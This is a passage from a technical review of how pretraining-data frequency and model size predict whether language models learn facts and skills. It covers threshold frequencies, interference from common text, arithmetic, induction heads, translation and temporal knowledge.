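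The equation explains 60% of the variance in the 384 scores (16 models on 24 topics). Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. The figures reported within single model families are higher, from 74% for Mistral to 94% for Llama, but they do not show that topic frequency predicts better within a family. A straight line fitted to each model's average score, with size as the only predictor, reproduces them, and each family has only three to six models. Average scores are also easier to predict than individual ones, and the same kind of line through all 16 models explains 79% of the variance in their averages.

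Straight lines are easier to use than the sigmoid for a quick estimate. Among the Llama models, the score rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across all the dense models, it rises by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the number of works on the topic.

Llama 3.1 8B has an average score of 0.32. A model with 70 billion parameters is 8.75 times as large, which is 0.94 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At a gain of 0.22 per tenfold increase, the forecast is 0.32 + 0.22 × 0.94 = 0.53. Two Llama models of that size scored 0.61 and 0.45.

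OpenAlex lists about 870 times as many works on climate change as on climate-smart agriculture for smallholders. That is 2.94 tenfold steps, so the other slope gives an expected difference of 0.08 × 2.94 = 0.24. Moving from the narrow topic to the broad one should help slightly more than making the model ten times as large.

The researchers included both 70-billion-parameter models when they fitted the slope. Mixture-of-experts models are a fairer test because the researchers left them out of the fit. These models use only some of their parameters for each token. The table compares their average scores with the equation's value for a typical topic in the study (about 38,000 works), using total parameters for P.

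| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Equation | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The equation's predictions are close for four of the seven models and much too high for the other three. Architecture cannot be the whole reason, because all seven are mixtures of experts. Dense models of equal size also differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Differences in training data and methods, which neither P nor S measures, probably account for much of this variation.

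The number of scholarly works is also a weak stand-in for frequency. A topic with more works gives a model more text to learn from but also more separate facts to learn, and the equation cannot distinguish these two effects. The models could also give any references, including only famous ones, so a high score on education does not mean that a model knows a typical paper in the field. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

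Independent evidence supports the part of the equation that concerns size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with public weights on 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Overall accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, so past models should remain a useful guide. However, Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the relationship look tidier than it is.

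### Stored but not recalled

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, and as known if it could also answer questions about the fact in two wordings and in both directions (which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

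For these models, rarity mainly affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

Small models still fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. A curve fitted to small models may therefore mostly describe storage, while a frontier model's errors are mostly failures to recall facts it has stored.

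The forecaster also has to specify how the question will be asked. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two wordings of the same question, but they did not place a false statement before it. When Fouilhé and colleagues did, changing the wording alone could change how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points.

### What this means for a single fact

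Suppose a model has a 30% chance of recalling each rare fact and a 70% chance of recalling each common one, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Average accuracy then follows frequency perfectly, but a forecaster who predicts failure for every rare fact and success for every common one will be wrong 30% of the time. Frequency explains only 16% of the variance in individual answers (0.04 out of 0.25). This is how the multilingual study could report a correlation of 0.93 for averages even though its predictions were wrong for so many single facts.

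The 60% that Smith and colleagues report also describes averages, because each score covers about ten references. The equation's errors have a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.20 when it predicts middling to high scores. If it predicts 0.5 for a topic, the actual score could therefore be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.86, and the uncertainty about a single paper on that topic is even greater. A forecast for a single fact is best stated as a probability, often close to 50%.

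Forecasts can improve when they account for how often the subject and answer appear together, whether the text names them explicitly, whether the fact is common in another language, and how many answers are plausible. None of these studies combined all four factors in one prediction, and none made its predictions before the model was trained.

Forecasts are more reliable for large groups of facts than for single facts, because individual surprises partly cancel out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a proof that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once, a developer can expect the model to invent at least a fifth of its answers about that kind of fact, but won't know which ones.

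If a model has a 30% chance of recalling each of 1,000 facts, and the outcomes are independent, it will almost certainly recall between 270 and 330 of them. The larger risk is that the 30% estimate is wrong for the whole model, as the equation's estimate of 0.50 was for GPT-OSS 120B. A forecaster can reduce this risk by testing an earlier model from the same family and shifting the curve to match. Some risk remains, because models in the same family can also differ. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters differed by 0.16.

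## The frequency below which a model learns nothing

In controlled experiments, if a fact makes up too little of the training text, a small model can learn nothing about it even after thousands of exposures, while a larger model trained on the same text learns it well. The share of the text at which a model begins to learn a fact is the threshold frequency. BLOOM's accuracy on trivia questions rises gradually with the number of relevant documents, but because of this threshold, the gradual rise may not mean that a model learns a little from every mention.

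### Equal counts, unequal results

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) used invented biographies to control how often each fact appeared. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program described these in five sentences, varying the wording and order each time. The researchers mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models from scratch on the mixture. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right city.

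One experiment varied the mixing ratio, which is the share of training tokens drawn from one source, in this case a set of 320,000 biographies. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, with the biographies repeated many times. At mixing ratios of 10%, 15% and 20%, it got 0.4% of the biographical facts right, no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 0.8% at a ratio of 25%, 7% at 30% and 58% at 45%.

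In another set of runs, the researchers changed the ratio but adjusted training length so that the model saw each biography the same number of times.

| Biographies' share of the text | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |

These runs differed in how much other text the model had to learn at the same time. A forecaster who knew only that the model would read each biography 400 times could not have distinguished them.

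Longer training did not make up for a low ratio. At 20%, Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, which repeated each biography about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy stayed near zero. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as an exponential curve fitted to higher ratios had predicted.

A larger model can learn at a ratio too low for a smaller one. In tests of models from 14 million to 410 million parameters at a fixed ratio, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. Lower ratios required larger models.

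The same pattern appeared in calculating the slope of a line between two points. The model reached 60% accuracy after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a procedure and not just a list of answers.

Chan and colleagues found a similar threshold when they taught models to say which of two countries is larger. They trained a 163-million-parameter model on 1.1 billion tokens, varying how much of the text stated such comparisons. The model learned the task when comparisons made up 0.1% of the text but never did at 0.01%. They tested no proportions in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Below the threshold, the model settled into choosing a country by its position in the question. Among the OLMo 2 models, which trained on natural text, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion version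 learned after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion.

### Where a model spends its capacity

The small model might have lacked the capacity to store more knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that a transformer can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if it trains until its loss stops falling. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The figure holds even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory.

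At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits. Each invented biography contains about 46 bits, enough to specify one of 33,600 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. All 320,000 biographies together contain about 15 million bits, a tenth of the model's capacity. A model of the same size also learned most of them when they made up 80% of the text. So the model had enough room for the biographies, but at low mixing ratios it stored other things instead.

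Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which the model has limited capacity to fill. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all the text, so the best use of each unit of capacity is to learn whatever lowers that average most.

If a model has not stored a fact whose answer contains H bits of information, it incurs a loss of H bits each time it has to predict that answer. If those predictions make up a share f of all its predictions, storing the fact lowers the average loss by f × H. Storing the fact takes H bits of capacity, so each bit of capacity used lowers the average loss by f, however long the answer is.

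The gain from learning ordinary web text shrinks as the model grows. In many experiments, the loss on such text has fallen as a power of model size. If M is the model's capacity, this gives

L(M) = C + A·M^(−a),

where C is the loss that no model can remove, and A and a are positive constants. The slope of this curve shows that one more bit of capacity lowers the loss by

aA·M^(−(a+1)).

When M is small, this is larger than f, so the model does best by spending every bit on web text. As M grows, the gain from web text falls until it equals f. Beyond that point, the fact is the better use of the next bit. A model therefore learns the fact only if

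f > aA·M^(−(a+1)).

The right-hand side is the threshold frequency. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the threshold also scales as model size to the power of −(a+1). (The full result divides f by the web text's share of the mixture, which makes little difference when the facts are a small part of it.)

This also explains why accuracy jumps suddenly. All the invented biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at about the same model size. The jump still spans a small range of model sizes, because the model needs enough extra capacity to hold them.

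The derivation assumes that the model reaches the lowest loss its capacity allows, so neither the length of training nor the order of the text matters. It also assumes that the facts are independent and that the web text contains no information about them. Real facts are often related to other text. For example, a person's language can be predicted from the fact that the person is a Brazilian politician, so a model that has stored that fact needs less capacity to store the language.

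### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more frequent than others, and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 1%. For each model, they went through the groups from most to least frequent. Their estimate of the threshold was the frequency of the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%.

The threshold fell in proportion to model size raised to the power −1.152. A fit to the loss on web text gave a = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of −1.283. The two exponents are close, especially since the prediction used only the web text.

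With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, because 10^1.152 is about 14. The predicted exponent gives 19. In the earlier experiment, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn when biographies made up 30% of the text. Each biography then appeared about once every 107 million tokens, or 9,400 times in a trillion. By the measured exponent, a model with 700 million parameters would need about 660 appearances per trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion would need about 47. The predicted exponent would lower the last figure to about 25, so a modest error in the exponent nearly halves the forecast for a model a hundred times larger.

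These figures are shares of the text, so if a developer doubles the corpus by adding unrelated text, a fact needs twice as many mentions to stay above the threshold. Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, had little effect in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

For real facts, the researchers used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views as a proxy for its frequency. For each model, they estimated the lowest popularity above which the model answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This cutoff generally fell as a power of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but the exponent differed between families.

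This check supports the link between size and rarity, but not the sudden jump, because even a gradually rising curve reaches 60% at some point. The relationship is also loose. Gu and colleagues fitted it to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, which OpenAI has not published. Their estimate was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### Learning more from less data

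If a source has a fixed share of the training text, every fact added to it makes the others rarer. The theory therefore predicts that a model can learn more when developers discard some of the facts.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, which made up 20% of the text. With all the biographies, accuracy was 0.4%. When the researchers kept a random quarter of them and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to 24%. It was 37% with half of the biographies and 40% with 56%, but fell to 1% with 62.5%. The last dataset had only 80,000 more biographies than the one before it, but this made each biography too rare to learn.

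The method also worked on real biographies of about 275,000 people from Wikipedia. The researchers continued training a 410-million-parameter model on text that was 10% biographies and tested it on birth dates. Keeping a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned. A second method kept every biography and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, which made each fact about three times as frequent without increasing the biographies' share of the text. The model then learned 20 times as many facts. This gain was much larger than the increase in frequency, as one would expect if many of the facts had been just below the threshold.

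Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, reach a similar conclusion using information theory. They show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows, and the shortfall is larger when some facts are much more common than others. In a talk on this work, Talwar proposed using the training loss to select data, to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. Chan and colleagues' experiments support evening out the frequencies, since their small model learned to compare countries sooner when all countries appeared about equally often. But this required choosing different documents, so other differences in the text may have contributed.

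### How common text overwrites rare text

The knapsack theory describes the model that training should produce, but not how training produces it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies this process, first in a simple network that learns up to 32 prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, some of which contribute more to the answer than others. The network's width limits how many features it can represent.

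The researchers define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength, meaning how much it contributes to the answer. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the 0.05 of the rare task's strongest feature. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for five learns that task's strongest feature.

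The order in which a network learns features depends on more than frequency. The network learns a strong feature of a rare task before a weak feature of a common one if the strong feature has higher utility. Complex tasks are harder to learn fully because they depend on many features, some of which have low utility.

In a network that is too narrow, learning a rare task becomes a loop of updating and forgetting. An example of the rare task changes the network's parameters in a way that helps with that task. The common examples that follow then change the same parameters back. In the simplest case, with one neuron and two tasks, the fraction of the gain that survives G common examples is about

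e^(−2ηG),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If η is 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of the gain after 10 common examples but only 14% after 100. By the time the next rare example arrives, it has to start almost from the beginning.

A wider network has room to learn the common task well. Once it predicts common examples accurately, they cause only small updates. These erase less of the gain from a rare example, so the gain lasts longer and the next rare example can add to it. Updates from common examples could therefore explain the forgetting that Chang, Park and colleagues measured in OLMo.

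When Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to 1 million, the network still did not learn the tasks that had not fitted into it. Their proofs assume linear networks and tasks that share no features. A language model can learn a rare task by reusing features it has already learned from common text, so the task may be easier to learn than the theory implies.

### Rare tasks in OLMo models

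Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two artificial tasks to this text that were unlikely to appear anywhere else. Both tasks used 100 random words, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words were followed by a third that indicated whether the first had the lower number. In the addition task, the third word was the one whose number equaled the sum of the first two, with 100 subtracted if the sum was above 99. The researchers kept half the word pairs out of training to test whether the models had learned the hidden numbers.

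The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and did better on pairs they had not seen. In the addition task, only the larger models learned to handle new pairs, and only when the examples were frequent enough.

Model size made less difference when the comparison task was common. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were also about equally good at the task, regardless of size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones kept improving. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real facts. Models trained on the same text mostly performed alike on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

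The researchers also looked for interference inside the models by identifying the neurons most involved in the comparison task and the direction in which those neurons' parameters would have to change to improve performance. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often moved these parameters along that direction by chance, which disrupted what the model had learned about the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, such updates were almost unrelated to that direction.

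One experiment tested whether the spacing of examples matters when their total number stays the same. The researchers inserted one comparison example in every batch, 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned less when the gaps were long.

Gu and colleagues' theory cannot explain this result, because it ignores the order of the text. Spacing may matter little when developers shuffle the whole corpus, since shuffling spreads most facts out. It could matter more when they introduce a source only at certain stages of training. A forecaster would then need to know both how much relevant text there is and when it appears in training.

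These experiments support the interference account, but they cover a narrow range of cases. Both tasks were artificial, and the models differed mainly in width. Huang and colleagues did not test models with more than about 4 billion parameters or unusually long training, and they note that extremely rare tasks might behave differently.

### Why average curves look smooth

Sharp thresholds can produce a smooth curve if they differ from fact to fact. Suppose a model learns each fact completely once the fact passes a certain number of mentions, and that this number ranges from 10 for the easiest facts to 100,000 for the hardest. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the model will have learned none of the facts with 10 mentions, half of those with 1,000 and all of those with 100,000. Average accuracy therefore rises by 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in mentions.

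Thresholds vary even between kinds of fact in the invented biographies. When the biographies made up 40% of the text, the 70-million-parameter model recalled 51% of the majors but only 17% of the birth dates, although both appeared equally often. Under the knapsack theory, both should have the same threshold. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of getting the day, month and year all right.

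Real text varies much more. Wikipedia, for example, contains both birth dates and scientific theories. Gu and colleagues therefore expect the jump to be less visible in such data, although each fact or procedure may still have its own threshold.

Differences in difficulty probably explain only part of BLOOM's gentle slope (about 10 percentage points of accuracy per tenfold increase in relevant documents). If they explained all of it, the thresholds would have to span ten tenfold steps, with the hardest fact needing 10 billion times as many documents as the easiest. Errors in the counts must also flatten the curve, since many of the documents counted as relevant did not state the fact. Lucky guesses raise accuracy on rare facts, which flattens the curve further.

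If most thresholds are close to a typical value, the average curve is S-shaped, like the sigmoid that Smith, Shock and colleagues fitted to scholarly references. A larger model lowers all the thresholds and shifts the curve toward rarer facts, but the size of the shift is uncertain. Gu and colleagues' measured exponent implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer, while in the equation for scholarly references, the same increase in size makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. Much of the difference may come from using the number of works as a stand-in for frequency.

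The number of mentions is most useful for forecasting whether a model will learn a fact when it is far above or far below the likely threshold. Near the threshold, a small counting error can reverse the forecast. The forecast also depends on the threshold for the model the developer plans to train, and a larger model may need fewer mentions. A small model's failure to learn a fact is therefore weak evidence that a large one will fail too, and a filter that removes enough text to prevent a small model from learning it may leave enough for a larger one.

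## Forecasting skills

A skill such as multiplication covers far more questions than any corpus could contain answers to. There are 10,000 ways to pick two whole numbers below 100, and each multiplication question can appear in digits, in words, in a table or in code. A forecaster can search the corpus for "23 × 18 = 414", but a model that has learned to multiply can answer without having seen that line, and finding the line does not show that the model can work out 23 × 19. Knowledge of a fact depends more directly on whether the corpus states it, because a model usually cannot work out where Dante was born from the birthplaces of other poets.

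A forecaster therefore has to count something less direct, either how often parts of the questions, such as the numbers in a sum, appear in the pretraining data, or how many texts there demonstrate how to do the task. Researchers have mostly counted the parts, which are much easier to find.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile. They then gave three models trained on that corpus questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged each model's accuracy over the second numbers. Their main measure, the performance gap, is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent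 tenth.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplication questions right, with a gap of 78 percentage points, and 88% of the addition questions right, with a gap of 17 points. The gaps grew to 90 and 22 points when the researchers instead ranked questions by how often the first number and the answer appeared within five words of each other.

In a harder version, the symbol "#" replaced the word "times", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 3% to 11% and widened the gap between common and rare numbers from 14 to 40 points, so the extra examples mostly helped with common numbers. An exception was converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, the model did this almost perfectly for both rare and common numbers.

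Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had really learned to multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on these two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Lack of exposure cannot fully explain the difference, because even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times. The most common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so part of the 78-point gap between common and rarer numbers probably reflects difficulty rather than frequency.

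*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test of whether models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their pretraining data. It tested models of eight sizes throughout training, counting only the text that each checkpoint had already processed. A correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers widened as training continued. Models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got any of the arithmetic right, however common the numbers were. The frequency of a number may therefore help to predict which arithmetic problems a model will get wrong once it has some ability to calculate, but it does not predict whether the model will acquire that ability.

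It is unclear whether current models are still less accurate with rare numbers than with common ones. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the scarcity of long and unusual numbers in training text as a cause of arithmetic errors, but it relies on earlier evidence that this scarcity affects accuracy. Repeating the original test would reveal little, because recent models are highly accurate on simple sums written in digits. If a model gets 99% of the questions right, its accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the numbers must be at least 90%, so the gap can be at most 10 points. A useful test of a reasoning model would need problems that it often gets wrong, with rare and common numbers matched for difficulty.

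A forecaster should not assume that a skill learned in one format will carry over to another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on 13 models that did sums well in digits but generally poorly in words. The researchers identified each model's numeric circuit, the internal components it uses for sums in digits, and measured how strongly the model used that circuit on each sum in words. Stronger use was associated with more correct answers, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English (about 14% of the variance), 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. This measurement requires a finished model, so it cannot be used to forecast the skill from text alone.

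Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, offer another explanation for arithmetic errors. They studied embeddings, the lists of values a model uses to represent tokens, and found a way to read a number from its embedding with almost perfect accuracy. The remaining imprecision explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to fit the expected pattern reduced those errors. A number's frequency in the pretraining data might affect arithmetic in this way, since training adjusts a rare number's embedding less often. If so, frequency should matter less once rare numbers also have precise embeddings.

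### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

The most successful forecast of a skill concerns a simple form of copying. If a story introduces a character called Gracie Howell and later mentions "Gracie", a good guess for the next word is "Howell". A model can make this guess even if the name never appeared in its training data. Transformers do this with induction heads, a type of attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). Induction heads raise the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

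*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer with two layers can predict "Howell" after "Gracie" when "Gracie Howell" appeared earlier in the text. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Howell" also records that "Gracie" came before it. When "Gracie" appears again, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, finds that position and raises the probability of "Howell". Researchers have linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but they disagree about how much of that ability depends on them.

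Induction heads form abruptly and early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings a developer chooses before training predict when this happens:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Here U is the number of updates before the heads begin to form, B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

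N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For these values, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens, which is about 0.3% of their training. Doubling the batch size would reduce the number of updates by 23% but increase the number of tokens by 55%, because each update would use twice as much text.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, unlike in the experiments on rare facts, where larger models had lower thresholds. The researchers fitted the formula to these same runs, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new runs would be. But the formula could be used to forecast new runs, because it uses no information from a trained model.

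Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when an induction head forms may not apply to every kind of data. In their formula, a longer context reduces the number of updates needed, but Muşat and colleagues prove that in a minimal copying task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. In that task, a longer context only adds more wrong answers to choose from. In ordinary text, it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, which may outweigh the greater difficulty.

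### How much repetition copying requires

The formula predicts when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text, but a model will not form them if its training text contains too little repetition. Aoyama and colleagues' models never formed them with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which words seldom recur. When the researchers kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of passages with a repeated word pair, more repetition produced stronger heads but did not significantly change when they appeared.

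To find the boundary, they trained 60 small models on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages. They controlled two properties of this text. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that repeat a token from earlier in the same context, such as the second "Gracie". Reliability, P_B, is the probability that the same token then follows as before, such as "Howell". They fitted a curve to the strength of the resulting heads, which gave the boundary

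P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378).

Induction heads tend to form when reliability is above a threshold, which falls as repeated tokens become more common. The threshold is about 89% when 1% of tokens are repeats, 37% when 10% are, and 16% when 90% are.

How reliably a pattern holds matters more than how often the model can use it, so counting repeated pairs can mislead. Suppose half of the tokens in a text are repeats, and each is followed by the same token as before 10% of the time. Repeated pairs then complete at 5% of positions. They also complete at 5% of positions if 10% of tokens are repeats and the same token follows half the time, but Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads only when trained on this second kind of text.

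Even when repetition was frequent and reliable, models trained on fully synthetic text where each word was independent of the one before did not form induction heads by the main measure, though other measures showed partial signs of copying. Near the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads, the result also depended on whether words fell into categories and whether a few words were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

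Copying is unusually easy to forecast because a program can find every example of it by comparing tokens. The forecast has limited practical value, though, because ordinary text contains enough repetition for induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, to form in almost any transformer with at least two layers.

### When counting words does not predict translation

Co-occurrence seems likely to predict how well a model translates single words, since a text containing both "dance" and the German "Tanz" may show that they mean the same thing. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Copy First, Translate Later* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens in nine languages. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens and evaluated the model on 100 concepts across all 72 combinations of source and target language.

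For each word pair, the researchers counted the source word, its translation and the passages where the two appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variance in when the model first translated the pair correctly. The frequency of the source word accounted for 45% of the explained variance, co-occurrence for 37% and the frequency of the translation for 18%. Co-occurrence therefore accounted for only about 3% of the total variance.

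Counts can be much better predictors for facts. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B's accuracy on a relation, with five examples in the prompt, had a correlation of 0.74 with how often the relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the pretraining data. But each data point was an average over a whole relation, which is easier to predict than accuracy on a single fact.

The way the translation model learned suggests why the counts did so poorly. At first, more than half of its outputs copied either the source word or a word from the examples. It sometimes copied the start of a word and finished it wrongly, as when it translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable". After about 11 billion training tokens, it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations.

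Körner and colleagues found that the ability to translate words developed inside the model before it was visible in the answers. They combined the model's middle layers from halfway through training with the first and last layers of the finished model, and this hybrid reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. The middle layers had apparently learned a general way to connect languages, which could help with many word pairs. Counts for one pair are therefore weak evidence of how a mechanism shared by all pairs develops. The training data also contained few direct translations, with estimated rates of parallel sentences ranging from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish.

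The 8.7% may understate the predictive value of counts. The model translated 58% of the word pairs correctly at some point but only 32% at the end. Many of the first successes therefore did not last, and their timing may have been partly luck. The test also used only fairly common words, which narrowed the range of frequencies.

A more serious problem is that the researchers counted each word's occurrences up to the training step at which the model first translated it. Pairs that the model learned late had more time to accumulate mentions, which could hide any advantage of frequent words. A forecaster also could not use these counts without already knowing when the model learned each word. Counting the words in a fixed stretch of text would avoid both problems.

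### When learning moves beyond co-occurrence

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how the predictive value of co-occurrence changed during training. They studied symbol grounding, which is how words become connected to the things they refer to. Their training data was made up of transcripts of conversations with children and descriptions of what was happening. Each word had one token in the descriptions and another in speech, so the model had to learn that the two tokens for "book" were related.

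For each of 100 common nouns, the researchers measured how much more probability the model gave to the spoken word when the scene contained the matching object instead of a different one. They also counted the 512-token chunks of training text that contained both of the noun's tokens.

Early in training, the logarithm of this count became a better predictor of which nouns had the strongest connection. It then became a worse predictor, while the connections kept getting stronger. This happened in transformers and in Mamba-2, another modern architecture, and also when images replaced the scene descriptions. In an LSTM, an older type of network, co-occurrence predicted the differences between nouns better and better, but the connections hardly strengthened.

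Wu and colleagues traced the improvement in transformers to attention heads in the middle layers that carry information from the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Disabling these heads made the correct word less probable, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The same head can be used for many nouns, so what the model learns from some nouns can help it predict others that have few co-occurrences.

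The correlation may also have fallen for a simpler reason. All 100 nouns were common in the training text, so the model may eventually have seen each one often enough that differences in count mattered less. Either way, a relationship fitted to an early checkpoint would have become less accurate as training continued. Michaelov and colleagues' formula for word probabilities also fitted best early in training.

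### What year does the model think it is?

Counts did better in a study of verb tense, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models prompts of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". A model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future.

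Researchers compared OLMo 2 with two sets of counts from samples of its training data. One set covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other any sentence containing both a year and one of the verbs. OLMo 2 was pretrained in two stages on different data, so they could check whether the model and the counts changed together. They also asked the model to state the current year and compared its answers with the year that appeared most often in the phrase "In [year]".

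| Measure | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Implied year, from counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Implied year, from counts within sentences | 2017 | 2023 |
| Implied year, OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| Implied year, OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Most frequent year in the data | 2008 | 2010 |
| Stated year, OLMo 2 1B | 2015 | 2011 |
| Stated year, OLMo 2 7B | 2016 | 2016 |

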